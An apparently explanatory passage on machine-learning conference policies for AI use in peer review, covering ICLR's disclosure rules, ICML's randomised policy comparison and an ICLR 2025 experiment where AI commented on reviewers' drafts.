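ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose their use of AI, and rejects papers whose authors used it extensively without disclosing it. It acts only when a person finds concrete evidence, such as invented references, because detection software can lead to false accusations. At ICML, authors can insist on a review without AI, and reviewers say which rules they would accept, according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*. The organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to either a ban on AI or a policy allowing limited use. According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, they will compare the outcomes, which could provide better evidence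 of whether such rules help.

Researchers have also tested having people write the review and AI comment on their draft. Wang and colleagues describe a randomised experiment at ICLR in 2025 in which 18,946 reviews received AI suggestions and reviewers revised 5,031 of those reviews. The revised reviews were clearer and more informative, and the AI was not used to set scores or make decisions. The experiment does not show that reviewers found more faults. But a safety team could adopt the method at little risk, because its members would read the evidence and reach their own conclusions before seeing the AI's comments.
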